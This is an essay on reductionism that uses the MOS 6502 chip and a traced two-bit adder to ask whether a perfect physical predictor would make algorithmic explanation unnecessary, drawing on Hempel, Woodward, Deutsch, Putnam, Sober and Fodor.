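# Predicting a computer from its physics and explaining it by its algorithms

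## One chip described at several levels

Any digital computer can be described in two ways. A physical description covers its particles, charges and voltages and the laws that govern them. An algorithmic description covers the steps it carries out on data, such as comparing two numbers and swapping them. Philosophers, neuroscientists and engineers disagree about how the two are related. If the laws of physics determine every event inside the machine, someone who knew its complete physical state could in principle predict everything it will do, and it is then unclear what the algorithmic description contributes.

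An algorithm is a finite list of definite steps that turns any allowed input into a result. Bubblesort, for example, sorts a list by repeatedly going through it, comparing each item with its neighbour and swapping the two if they are in the wrong order, until no swaps are needed. These steps can be described without mentioning silicon. A level of description is a choice of variables for describing a system, such as electron densities, voltages, ones and zeros, or program instructions.

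Computers suit this argument because people designed them. The mathematician George Ellis and the physicist Barbara Drossel chose them as a test case for this reason in *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (2019), hoping to follow events at every level. The MOS 6502, a microprocessor that MOS Technology launched in 1975, is a good example. It ran home computers such as the Apple II and the Commodore PET. It has 4,528 transistors by Ken Shirriff's count in *The 6502 microprocessor chip* (2013), few enough for a patient person to trace a circuit across a photograph of the silicon.

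### From charge carriers to a program

At the lowest level, charge carriers, mostly electrons, move through silicon. Manufacturers add impurities that leave some regions of the silicon rich in mobile electrons. A transistor has two such regions with a strip of different silicon between them. A thin layer of insulating oxide covers the strip, and a conductor on top of the oxide acts as the control terminal. A positive voltage on that terminal draws electrons into the strip until they form a channel through which current can pass from one region to the other. A description at this level covers how electrons drift, diffuse and collide with impurities and with vibrations of the crystal.

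One level up, engineers treat a transistor as a switch and ignore nearly all of that physical detail, including the individual electrons, the heat they give off and the brief interval in which the channel is half formed. Ellis and Drossel give the rule that current flows if the control voltage is above a threshold and does not flow otherwise.

The digital description also leaves out the exact voltage. On the data pins of the 6502 family, according to the maker's data sheet, Commodore Semiconductor Group's *6500 Microprocessors* (1985), an input of 2.0 V or more counts as high and an input of 0.8 V or less counts as low. A high output must be at least 2.4 V and a low output at most 0.4 V, which leaves a 0.4 V margin for noise in each case. A pin at 1.4 V is in a definite physical state but counts as neither high nor low. The digital description therefore works only while voltages stay out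 of the range between the two input thresholds, except when crossing it quickly.

Switches combine into logic gates. Of the 4,528 transistors, 3,510 are switches. The other 1,018 are pull-ups, which behave like resistors and raise a wire to the positive supply unless switches connect it to ground. When two switches are in series between a wire and ground, the wire goes low only if both close. With high as 1 and low as 0, this circuit is a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. If the switches are side by side instead, either one can pull the wire low, which makes a NOR gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 0.

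A gate's truth table lists its output for every input but doesn't show how its transistors are arranged. The circuit that Shirriff traces flags sums too large for a signed byte. Its gate diagram shows an AND gate feeding a NOR gate, but in the silicon one group of four transistors does both jobs, and no wire carries the signal drawn between the two gates.

Truth tables also leave out time. Every gate takes time to respond, and in arithmetic these delays add up because each column needs the carry from the previous one. NESdev Wiki's *Incrementers and adders* describes a way to shorten the delay in circuits that add 1 to a number. In this technology an AND gate is a NAND gate followed by an inverter, so a carry that crosses N columns passes through 2N gates. If every other column passes on the carry inverted, with 0 standing for 1, then NAND and NOR gates alternate and the carry passes through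 only N gates. Both circuits would have the same arithmetic description.

A row of one-bit adders makes a byte-wide adder, which is part of the chip's arithmetic logic unit. Above that level, the description is mostly about data moving between registers, which each hold one byte. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that enable or disable the registers and the arithmetic unit, carries it out, and fetches the next. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) notes that this description largely ignores what individual transistors do.

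At the program level, adding two numbers takes four instructions from MOS Technology's *MCS6500 Microcomputer Family Programming Manual* (1976). LDA loads a byte into the accumulator, the register that holds the number being worked on. CLC clears the carry flag, a bit that records whether the last sum exceeded 255. ADC adds a second byte and the carry flag to the accumulator. STA stores the result. Larger numbers need two bytes each, and the programmer adds the low bytes first. For 384 + 128, the low bytes are 128 and 128. They sum to 256, which leaves 0 in the accumulator and sets the carry flag. The high bytes, 1 and 0, plus the carry make 2, which represents 2 × 256 = 512. This is column addition again, with whole bytes as the digits. The program works with any kind of adder circuit.

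### One plus three, told three times

A two-bit adder is small enough to trace completely, and 1 + 3 is a useful example because both columns produce a carry. In binary, 1 is 01, 3 is 11 and the answer, 4, is 100. One workable circuit has 23 switches and 13 pull-ups. It uses the same kinds of parts as the 6502 but is simpler than the 6502's own adder. In this example, the supply is 5 V, a switch closes when its control voltage passes 1 V, and a wire with a closed path to ground settles at 0.2 V.

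The first description gives the voltages on the wires. Four input wires carry the two numbers. Wire a1 is at 0.2 V, and a0, b1 and b0 are at 5 V. Wires a0 and b0 control two switches in series below a wire n0. Both wires are above the threshold voltage, so both switches close, charge drains from n0, and its voltage falls to 0.2 V. The switch below the next wire, c1, needs a higher voltage to stay closed, so it opens and the pull-up raises c1 to 5 V. Wire c1 then closes a switch below the output s0, which drops to 0.2 V.

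On the other side of the circuit, a1 is too low to complete the series path below n1, so n1 stays at 5 V and pulls down g1. Wire b1 alone is enough to pull down r1. With g1 and r1 both low, nothing holds p1 down, so it rises to 5 V. Wires p1 and c1 then complete the path below n2, which falls. The wire k1 behind n2 rises and pulls the output s1 down to 0.2 V. Wires n1 and n2 control the series path below the last output, c2. Since n2 is low, that path is broken and c2 rises to 5 V. The three outputs c2, s1 and s0 have settled at 5 V, 0.2 V and 0.2 V.

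The second description replaces each voltage with a digit and each group of transistors with a gate. The table shows all three descriptions side by side.

| Wire | Voltage | Gate | Column addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| n0 | 0.2 V | NAND(a0, b0) = NAND(1, 1) = 0 | – |
| c1 | 5 V | NOT n0 = 1 | carry from the units column |
| r0 | 0.2 V | NOR(a0, b0) = NOR(1, 1) = 0 | – |
| s0 | 0.2 V | NOR(c1, r0) = NOR(1, 0) = 0 | units digit |
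| n1 | 5 V | NAND(a1, b1) = NAND(0, 1) = 1 | – |
| g1 | 0.2 V | NOT n1 = 0 | – |
| r1 | 0.2 V | NOR(a1, b1) = NOR(0, 1) = 0 | – |
| p1 | 5 V | NOR(g1, r1) = NOR(0, 0) = 1 | – |
| n2 | 0.2 V | NAND(p1, c1) = NAND(1, 1) = 0 | – |
| k1 | 5 V | NOT n2 = 1 | – |
| r2 | 0.2 V | NOR(p1, c1) = NOR(1, 1) = 0 | – |
| s1 | 0.2 V | NOR(k1, r2) = NOR(1, 0) = 0 | twos digit |
| c2 | 5 V | NAND(n1, n2) = NAND(1, 0) = 1 | carry from the twos column |

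The third description is the column addition that children learn, done in binary. In the units column, 1 and 1 make 10, which gives a 0 and a carried 1. In the twos column, 0, 1 and the carried 1 make 10, which again gives a 0 and a carried 1. No columns remain, so the last carry becomes the leading digit, and the answer is 100. Only four of the thirteen wires have names in column addition.

The same voltages can also represent a different sum. Programmers who need negative numbers usually let 11 stand for −1 in a two-bit system and ignore the final carry. Under this interpretation, the circuit has computed 1 + (−1) = 0. On the full chip, according to the *MCS6500 Microcomputer Family Programming Manual*, programmers can do signed arithmetic "without changing the adder" by interpreting the results differently.

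### Supervenience

One level supervenes on another when nothing can differ at the higher level unless something differs at the lower level. If the units digit in the example had been 1 instead of 0, some voltage would have had to differ too. The reverse is not true, since a wire can drift from 5 V to 4.7 V without changing any digit.

The 6502's adder has a decimal mode, in which the bytes 0111 1001 and 0001 0100 stand for 79 and 14 and add to 1001 0011, or 93. In ordinary binary mode, the same two bytes add to 1000 1101. The two modes differ physically as well as arithmetically, because the programmer selects the mode by setting a flag, and the flag is a voltage. However, the adder can be in exactly the same state for signed and unsigned addition. If there is a fact about which of these it is doing, that fact must depend on something outside the adder, such as what the rest of the program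 does with the result or what the programmer meant by it. Supervenience can still hold, but only if the lower level includes more than the adder.

It is also a relation at a single moment. Ellis and Drossel accept that it holds for computers at any one time, but deny that the lower-level state at one time always fixes the higher-level state later. One of their examples is a machine whose operator has not yet loaded the program, so nothing in the machine determines what it will be running in an hour. That seems right about the machine, but the example is less convincing once the physical state includes the operator and the rest of the room. They also rely on the contested claim that physics at the lowest level is not causally complete.

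### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr proposed a rather different kind of level. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he argued that the nervous system needs to be understood at "four nearly independent levels of description". The version that became standard has three, which Jonas and Kording put as questions: what problem is the system solving, what procedure does it use, and how do its physical parts carry out that procedure?

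For the two-bit adder, the problem is to add two numbers from 0 to 3. The procedure is to add column by column, carrying when needed. The material is silicon switches and pull-ups. A circuit that looked up the answer in a list of all sixteen possible pairs would solve the same problem by a different procedure.

The word "nearly" matters in Marr's phrase because he thought the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. The inverted carries in small chips are a modest example, since designers use them because NAND and NOR gates take few transistors to build. Marr's three levels also don't match the rungs of the chip one for one. Gates are the material of an adder, but a NAND gate has its own job and is made of transistors, so the same three questions apply at each rung.

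### Three claims under one name

People use the word "reductionism" for at least three claims, and it is easy to mistake a defense of one for a defense of another. The claim about composition is that the chip consists entirely of physical parts, with no extra ingredient that does the adding. The claim about prediction is that everything the chip does follows from the state of those parts and the laws that govern them. The claim about explanation is that an account of the parts is the best explanation of what the chip does, or even the only one.

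Ellis and Drossel accept that a chip is made of ions and electrons, which they put at the bottom of their own hierarchy, but they reject the claim that its behavior can be predicted from physics. They cite the physicist Anthony Leggett, who called supposed derivations of solid-state physics from microscopic principles "almost all bogus". In his view, even Ohm's law follows from the equations for electrons only with approximations that nobody would think of without already knowing the answer. This is a serious objection to the idea that higher-level laws can be derived from lower-level ones, but a weaker objection to predicting particular events. To predict what one chip will do next, it would be enough to compute each state from the one before, without using any general law about resistance.

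In *Reductionism* (2008), the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for the reductionist view that levels belong to our models and that in reality "there is only the most basic level". Engineers model the airflow around a Boeing 747 without representing quarks. Yudkowsky argues that a quark-level model would predict the flight better, if anyone could build and run it, and would not need an element representing a wing. The model would still contain the facts about the wings implicitly, and a person could work them out. By the same reasoning, a quark-level model of the 6502 would have no element for the carry, though someone who knew where to look could recover it.

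Nobody can run such a model, so we can only infer that it would be more accurate. For the 6502, that inference looks fairly safe. A group of enthusiasts, Visual6502, photographed the near-identical 6507, worked out its wiring and wrote a simulator that tracks every wire and transistor. The simulator runs Donkey Kong, and Jonas and Kording later used it for their experiments.

Yudkowsky's essay commits him to the claims about composition and prediction, but his position on explanation is less clear. His reason for using higher-level models is that the full calculation would take far too long and need far too much memory. This leaves open whether we would still need those models if time and memory were unlimited.

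### What the algorithm might be dispensable for

A perfect predictor would compute any system's future from its physical state and the laws of physics, and would offer nothing else. Given the adder and its four input voltages, it would return the three output voltages. Would someone with this predictor still have a use for "add and carry"?

Whether the algorithmic description is dispensable may depend on whether someone wants to predict, explain or design. Someone who wants a prediction wants to know which output wires will be high. Someone who wants an explanation asks why those wires are high and the others are not, and perhaps why the same thing happens in every adder that gets these inputs. A designer wants to build something that does not exist yet, such as a four-bit adder or one in a different material, so there is no physical state to work from until there is a design. Even if the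 algorithmic description is dispensable for prediction, it would take separate arguments to show that it is dispensable for explanation and for design.

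## Why a perfect prediction need not be an explanation

On one influential theory, a perfect predictor would explain everything it predicts. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument whose premises state particular conditions and general laws, and whose conclusion describes the event. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, the deduction must use at least one law, and the premises must be testable and true. Philosophers now call this the deductive-nomological model, where "nomological" means roughly "involving laws".

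Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which makes more room inside, so the level falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass. Both movements follow from the laws of expansion and conduction, together with a few facts about the thermometer and the water.

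In this scheme, the same argument is an explanation if someone supplies the premises after the mercury has moved, and a prediction if someone works it out beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim considered this difference merely pragmatic. They also held that an explanation is fully adequate only if its premises could have been used to predict the event. By this standard, "The car turned over because a tire blew out" is incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

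The two-bit adder's output voltages can be deduced from its four input voltages, its wiring and the laws of semiconductor physics. By Hempel and Oppenheim's standard, that deduction fully explains why wire c2 ended up at 5 V, even though it doesn't involve the concept of addition. If they are right, once we can predict the adder's behavior without the algorithmic description, we can also explain it without that description.

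### Deductions that explain nothing

With the sun 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-meter flagpole casts a ten-meter shadow. We can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and the deduction seems to explain why the shadow is that long. We can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. This second deduction meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, but the pole isn't ten meters tall because of its shadow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* lists this among the best-known counterexamples to their model.

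Similarly, the adder outputs 6 only when it adds 3 and 3, so anyone who reads 6 on the output wires can deduce that all four input wires were high, even though the output does not explain why they were high.

A falling barometer, another standard case, is good evidence that a storm is coming, but only because a drop in air pressure causes both. James Woodward (1997) points out in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that fiddling with the dial will neither cause nor prevent a storm. In the adder, n0 and r0 are related in the same way, since both depend on the two units digits. Wire n0 is low only when both digits are 1, and r0 is then low too, so a low n0 is a perfect sign of a low r0. But if both digits are 0 and an engineer grounds n0 with a probe, r0 stays high.

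The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave a third kind of case. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, and John Jones regularly takes them. It follows that Jones will not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

The flagpole and barometer examples are weak objections to a perfect predictor, because a predictor that computes forward from the whole physical state starts from causes rather than from shadows or dials. The pills example is a stronger objection. The whole state of a chip includes the impurities in idle circuits, the warmth of the package and the exact voltage on wires that only had to be above 1 V. Nearly all of that is irrelevant to why the answer was 4, and the deduction does not separate it from what is relevant.

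Elliott Sober thinks the worst anyone can say about extra low-level detail in an explanation is that it "explains too much", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023). He also thinks physics has an objective kind of completeness that other sciences lack, because every event has a full set of physical causes. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, however, questions whether the ideal explanation is one that nobody could compute and that is full of irrelevant detail. An ordinary explanation in economics presumably has some enormous set of facts about particles behind it, and the entry doubts that we should judge the economist's explanation against an account of those facts.

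### Deutsch's oracle

The best-known argument that prediction is not enough comes from the physicist David Deutsch's *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). Deutsch argues against instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory's only content is its predictions and that any explanation it offers is inessential. He imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist leaves an "oracle" on Earth, a device that can predict the outcome of any possible experiment but provides no explanations. If instrumentalists were right, we would have no further use for scientific theories once we had the oracle, except as entertainment.

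Suppose we want to build an interstellar spaceship. The oracle only answers questions about experiments, so we have to give it a design and the details of a test flight. It then predicts how the ship would perform on that flight. It can't supply the design, and if it predicts that the ship will explode on takeoff, it can't tell us how to prevent the explosion. We would have to work that out ourselves, and Deutsch argues that we could not even begin without understanding how the ship was supposed to work.

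The oracle would still be very useful. Nobody would need to build prototypes, and test pilots could use flight simulators that run on its predictions instead of risking their lives. Physicists could do without particle accelerators. But they would first need a theory and an idea for testing it, so the oracle would replace experiments, not theories. It would not replace all experiments, because someone would have to describe each one to it, and some would take longer to describe than to do. Deutsch adds that the physical world is already an oracle of this kind. It gives the result of any experiment we manage to set up, but no explanation.

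Deutsch concedes that a few users, such as people who want a weather forecast, might be almost satisfied with bare predictions, but only if the predictions were complete and perfect. Real forecasts are neither, and the reasons behind them help people judge how far to rely on them. For example, Deutsch would take more precautions if tomorrow's wind depended on a distant hurricane than if it depended on a nearby area of high pressure.

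Deutsch (1998), in *A new fabric of reality?*, makes a similar argument about medicine. With extraordinary luck, doctors might cure a disease with a drug whose mechanism nobody knows, but they would need an explanation to get any further, such as wiping the disease out. He concludes that predictions by themselves are "useless", which seems too strong given what he says about the flight simulators.

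The spaceship example also mixes explanation with design, and whether designers need explanations is a separate question. A further problem is that the engineers could ask the oracle about the same ship with a different valve, then with a thicker fuel line, and so on. If one of these changes prevented the explosion, they would have learned something about its cause from predictions alone. Deutsch could reply that they need some understanding to choose which of the countless possible changes to try. That is true of engineers with limited time, but less clearly true in principle.

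### The copper atom on Churchill's nose

Deutsch's other example is a copper atom at the tip of the nose of Winston Churchill's statue in Parliament Square, London. His explanation of how the atom got there starts with Churchill, who sat in the nearby House of Commons as prime minister and whose thinking and leadership helped the Allies win the war. People customarily honor such figures with statues, and sculptors traditionally make them of bronze, which contains copper.

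A complete physical theory could in principle predict the atom's position, or at least its probability, from the state of the solar system at some earlier date. The calculation would follow the atom from the mine through the smelter to the sculptor's studio. It would have to include the atoms in the miners and the sculptor, and atoms all over the planet that were taking part in what we call the Second World War. Deutsch claims that someone who could follow all this would know that the atom's arrival was inevitable, or likely, but would still not understand why it was there. To understand that, they would have to find out what about those arrangements of atoms tended to put copper in that place, which would lead them to concepts such as war and leadership. He later said in *Hans Ulrich Obrist Interview with David Deutsch* that a full history of the atoms contains the idea of honoring someone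 in one sense but lacks it in another.

The example is persuasive, but it depends on how we read the question. Churchill's career explains why there is copper at that spot, but not why this particular atom is there rather than another from the same ingot, since any copper atom would have done equally well. The atom's trajectory explains why it was this one. So Deutsch goes too far when he says that the low-level account "would explain nothing", although few people would ask the question it answers.

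Deutsch also thinks we can explain things that we can't predict. Nobody can predict the next number on a fair roulette wheel, but someone who understands how the wheel works can explain why. His view contradicts Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that a fully adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, although their 1948 analysis covered only laws without exceptions, not statistical laws.

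### Explaining as answering what-if questions

Deutsch says a lot about what explanation isn't, but doesn't give an exact account of it. Woodward gives one in his theory of interventionism, in which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An explanation of Y shows how Y would have been different if its causes had been different. In Woodward's terms, it answers "what if things had been different questions".

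His main example is the electric field around a long, straight wire with charge spread evenly along it. The strength of the field is

E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant of nature. The formula follows from Coulomb's law, the basic law of electric force, so Hempel and Oppenheim would call the derivation an explanation. Woodward agrees that it is one, but for another reason. The formula shows that doubling the charge would double the field and that doubling the distance would halve it. The same method also gives the field for a wire bent into a circle, or for a charged sphere. And we can see what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

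An intervention on X must be the only cause of the change in X, affect Y only through X, and not be correlated with any other cause of Y. Lowering the air pressure over a whole region would move the barometer and bring on a storm, but it is not an intervention on the barometer, because it affects the storm by another route. Turning the dial by hand is an intervention, and it would not affect the storm. If Jones stopped taking his pills, it would make no difference to him either. Making a flagpole taller would lengthen its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by moving a lamp would not change the pole's height.

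A natural process can count as an intervention even if no person could carry it out, and Woodward also allows some interventions that are physically impossible. His definition of an intervention uses the notion of a cause, so it can't define causation in terms of something more basic. He argues that it is still useful because an experimenter can know enough about how a change to X came about without already knowing whether X affects Y.

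On this theory, some explanations are deeper than others. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling body near the ground. Newton's law of gravity gives that speed and also what it would be if the Earth were heavier or the body were much farther away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal explanation calls Newton's account deeper because it answers more what-if questions about the same fall.

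### Why did the processor output 4?

Suppose the adder has received 1 and 3 and returned 4, and someone asks why. One answer is a log of the voltage on all seventeen wires at every moment of the run. Another is that the adder adds its inputs.

The log records far more about what happened than the statement "It adds its inputs" does. But without the circuit diagram or the laws of physics, the log doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. The statement covers all sixteen pairs of inputs. It implies that 1 and 2 would have given 3, and that 2 and 2 would also have given 4, because the output depends only on the sum of the inputs.

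For other changes, someone could work out the effect from the gate diagram but not from the rule for addition. If a fault had held wire n2 at 5 V, for example, wire c2 would have gone low and s1 high, and the adder would have returned 2.

| Change | Result | Log of the run | "It adds its inputs" | Gate diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1 and 2 | 3 | no answer | answer | answer |
| Inputs 2 and 2 | 4 | no answer | answer | answer |
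| Wire n2 stuck at 5 V | 2 | no answer | no answer | answer |
| Supply at 4.7 V, not 5 V | 4 | no answer | no answer | no answer |

The rule for addition also has limits, like many useful generalizations. The entry on causal explanation gives the example of a spring that obeys Hooke's law, pulling back in proportion to how far it is stretched, until it is stretched so far that it breaks. Woodward accepts such generalizations as explanatory if they hold under some interventions. "It adds its inputs" holds when someone changes the inputs to other clear highs and lows, but fails when someone cuts a wire.

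### A simulator that starts from any state

A perfect predictor is harder to dismiss as an explanation than a log, because it accepts any physical state, including states that never occurred. We could run it with the second input set to 2, with n2 held at 5 V, or with the supply lowered to 4.7 V, and we would get an answer for every row of the table. If explaining means answering what-if questions, the predictor explains the computer better than either the rule for addition or the gate diagram, and there no longer seems to be a difference between predicting and explaining.

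According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal explanation, the philosophers Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake have raised a general version of this objection to Woodward's interventionism. They argue that a lowest-level account will always answer more what-if questions than a higher-level one. Interventionism would then imply that the lowest-level account is the best explanation of everything, including why a processor returned 4.

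Deutsch would not accept that the simulator explains anything. He compares an archive of planetary positions with a formula that generates them. The formula covers infinitely many more cases, but he denies that someone who has memorized it understands the planets any better. This is plausible for a formula that only takes a date and returns a position, but less so for one that also includes the sun's mass as a variable, because we could vary the mass and see how the orbits depend on it. The simulator is more like the second formula, so Deutsch's comparison does not rule out that it explains something.

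Each run of the simulator pairs one exact starting state with one exact outcome. Suppose we begin with the state that led to 4 and make small changes. We raise input a1 from 0.2 V to 0.3 V, then move an impurity atom, then cool the package by one degree. Each change alters the final voltages very slightly. Then we raise a1 to 5 V, and the output wire s1 goes from low to high. We have to work out for ourselves that the last change is the important one, and that 0.2 V and 0.3 V belong in one class and 5 V in another, because the results don't include either judgment.

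The simulator returns the positions and motions of particles, not a 4. To ask why the processor output 4, we must already be using a higher-level description, one that groups together a huge number of final states because they all count as high, low, low on the output wires.

An obvious reply is that this is about us, not the chip. People need groups because they can't keep track of every particle or compare every run. A mind without those limits could consider all the runs at once and wouldn't need the groups. This is close to Yudkowsky's view that levels belong to our models and not to reality. Deutsch attributes this kind of view to both reductionists and instrumentalists, who he says have to treat the higher-level sciences as "merely a matter of convenience", used because the real calculation is too hard.

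### What the real calculation would cost

Deutsch notes that computers can work out the motion of a few interacting particles in some detail, but that even the smallest visible speck contains trillions of atoms. A 6502 chip is about 4 mm on a side, so if the silicon is half a millimeter thick, its volume is 0.008 cubic centimeters. At 5 × 10²² atoms per cubic centimeter, it contains about 4 × 10²⁰ atoms. Simulations of moving atoms typically advance in steps of about a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so simulating one second of the chip's operation takes about 10¹⁵ steps. With 1,000 arithmetic operations per atom per step, simulating that second would take roughly 4 × 10³⁸ operations.

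A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 13 trillion years, roughly 900 times the age of the universe. Simulating only the top five micrometers of silicon, where the transistors are, would reduce this to 130 billion years.

Even this calculation is too crude, since it treats atoms as small classical balls and leaves out the electrons that carry the current. Electrons obey quantum mechanics, and the work required for an exact quantum calculation grows much faster with the number of particles. For n particles with two possible states each, an ordinary computer needs 2ⁿ numbers just to store the general state. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A quantum computer would avoid this exponential growth, but would still need at least one quantum bit per particle.

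Simulating a computer at a higher level takes far less computation. The estimates below assume a 6502 running at one million clock cycles per second, ten operations to simulate each transistor in each half-cycle, and a hundred to simulate each program instruction.

| Simulation of one second | Updates per second | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁰ classical atoms | 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10³⁸ |
| 4,528 transistors | 2 million | 9 × 10¹⁰ |
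| Program instructions | about 300,000 | 3 × 10⁷ |

At a billion operations per second, the transistor version takes a minute and a half and the instruction version about three hundredths of a second. Nearly all of the reduction in computing time comes from replacing atoms with switches. The time needed to simulate the physics is therefore a good reason to use some higher-level description, but not necessarily an algorithmic one. For a chip this small, a simulator that tracks only switches and wires predicts perfectly well without representing addition.

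### If computation were free

These figures show what is impossible in practice. They can't show that a physical description would be insufficient in principle, because that would mean something was still missing after the calculation was finished. Deutsch similarly says that a theory predicts something "in principle" if the prediction follows logically from it, even if nobody could carry out the computation in our universe.

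With unlimited computing power and memory, nobody would need to group states to save time, but whether a given grouping works would still be a fact about the chip. The exact voltage of a1 makes no difference to the output digits as long as it stays well below the threshold, and the same is true well above it. An analog circuit whose output voltage is the sum of its input voltages has no such groups, because any change to one input alone changes the output.

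The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal explanation calls this relation "screening off". Coarse variables screen off finer details if, once we know the values of the coarse variables, the details make little or no further difference to what we want to explain. The temperature and pressure of a gas approximately screen off the motions of its molecules. In the adder, the input digits screen off the input voltages when we want to explain the output digits, but not when we want to explain the exact output voltages.

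This gives interventionists a partial answer to Franklin-Hall and Weslake. The physical account lets us answer more what-if questions, but most of the extra ones concern things like faults, heat and tiny differences in voltage. When a change of input produces clearly high or low voltages, "it adds its inputs" is enough to answer every question about the output digits.

An explanation can also be too abstract. We could say that the processor returned 4 because its inputs were one of the pairs that give 4. That is true and leaves out all the irrelevant physics, but it explains almost nothing. Replying to Franklin-Hall on this problem, Blanchard (2020) argues in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* that interventionism favors moderately abstract explanations because they balance the specific and the general. "It adds its inputs, which were 1 and 3" seems about right by that standard,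 since it also shows what the processor would have returned for other inputs.

If the unlimited mind only ran the simulations, it would know every outcome without having noticed that the runs fall into groups. If it also drew every conclusion that follows from them, it would find the grouping and see that the output digits always represent the sum of the inputs. It would then have derived the algorithmic description, not done without it. Deutsch calls the corresponding step in the copper atom example a creative task. For a mind with unlimited time, it might be no more than a long search through possible groupings, and the defenders of the simulator may well be right about that.

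## The same algorithm on different physics

One algorithm can run on physically different devices, which philosophers call multiple realization. An adder can be made of silicon, of relays (switches that electromagnets open and close) or of dominoes. All three devices turn 1 and 3 into 4, and an engineer could start from the same rule of column addition to design each one. A mind that had simulated every possible run of the silicon adder might find the grouping of voltages under which it adds, but that grouping wouldn't help with the relays or the dominoes.

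When the two-bit adder adds 1 and 3, the units column produces a carry. The carry's physical form depends on the device.

| Device | A carry of 1 | A carry of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon switches | wire at 5 V | wire at 0.2 V |
| Silicon switches, inverted carry | wire at 0.2 V | wire at 5 V |
| Relays | current in a coil | no current in the coil |
| Dominoes | a row falls | the row stays up |

A physical definition of "carry" would have to list these cases one by one, and the list would grow whenever an inventor tried a new material. Even within one chip, the same voltage can stand for a carry of 1 in one column and 0 in the next if the designers invert the carry in every other column.

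### A square peg and a round hole

The best-known example in this debate is the philosopher Hilary Putnam's peg and board, from *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975). The board has two holes, a circle 1 inch across and a square 1 inch on a side. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. The diagonal of its face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is too long for the circle. As long as the peg and the board are rigid, this geometry explains the result equally well for oak and for steel.

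A physicist with unlimited computing power could also deduce the result from the atoms in the peg and the board. But in a passage that Andrew Lugg quotes in *Putnam on reductionism*, Putnam argued that being able to deduce what a system does from its elementary particles does not mean that we can explain it from them. He didn't much care whether people called the atomic deduction a "terrible" explanation or no explanation at all. He thought the explanation from the peg's dimensions was objectively better because it was more general.

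Size and rigidity are physical properties too, so the example only favors a coarse physical description over a fine one. The adders are a harder case for a reductionist because they don't even share a shape.

Sober, who thinks that low-level detail at worst explains too much, uses the same peg in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (1999). It would be a mistake to say that the peg went through the square hole because it was green, since the color had no effect. But we can't show that the atoms are irrelevant just because a peg with different atoms and the same dimensions would also have gone through. We would also have to ask what would have happened if the dimensions had been different and every atom had stayed the same, which is impossible.

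Sober's other example is smoking. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂. If P stands for smoking and Q for lung cancer, then

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) Pr(A₂ | P).

The risk from smoking is an average of the risks from the two carcinogens, weighted by how often smokers inhale each one. If one is much more dangerous than the other, a doctor who knows which one a patient inhaled can explain the cancer better than a doctor who only knows that the patient smoked.

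The same can happen with adders. Suppose relay adders return the right sum 99% of the time and silicon adders 99.99% of the time, and half of all adders are of each type. An adder picked at random then has a 99.495% chance of returning the right sum, which is not true of either type. Sober concludes that general explanations have breadth and detailed ones have depth, and that which to prefer is a matter of taste.

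This seems right about the relay adder's mistakes, but less so about the peg. The peg's dimensions and rigidity screen off its atoms, just as the adder's input digits screen off the exact voltages, and this doesn't depend on anyone's taste. It shows only that nearly everything in the atomic account is unnecessary, not that the account fails to explain.

### Gresham's law

In *Special Sciences* (1974), the philosopher Jerry Fodor applied multiple realization to laws as well as single events. He used "special science" to mean any science other than basic physics, such as economics or psychology. He accepted that every event these sciences study is physical, but denied that their laws therefore reduce to laws of physics.

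To reduce a law that says S₁ brings about S₂, we would need three other laws:

S₁ ↔ P₁

S₂ ↔ P₂

P₁ → P₂

The first two are "bridge laws", which match each kind of event in the special science with one physical kind. The third is a law of physics. Fodor's example is Gresham's law in economics, "bad money drives out good". When coins of the same face value contain different amounts of silver, people spend the ones with less and hoard the ones with more. Every payment is a physical event, but some involve strings of shell beads, others dollar bills, and others a signature on a check. A physical description of them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated cases joined by "or".

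Fodor imagines an immortal physicist who compiles this list once history is over. The list would cover every payment anyone ever made, but a law must also cover payments people could have made and didn't. He also doubts that a list of laws is itself a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and another that friction produces heat, but nobody would add a third law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat.

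Fodor thought we would need psychology even if neurons were large and easy to observe, because of "the way the world is put together". Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks levels exist only in our models. Fodor also expected the laws of special sciences to have exceptions that a lower-level science could explain. For example, the rule that the adder adds its inputs fails if wire n2 sticks at 5 V, and an engineer would look for the reason in the silicon. In a relay adder, the reason might be dirt on a contact.

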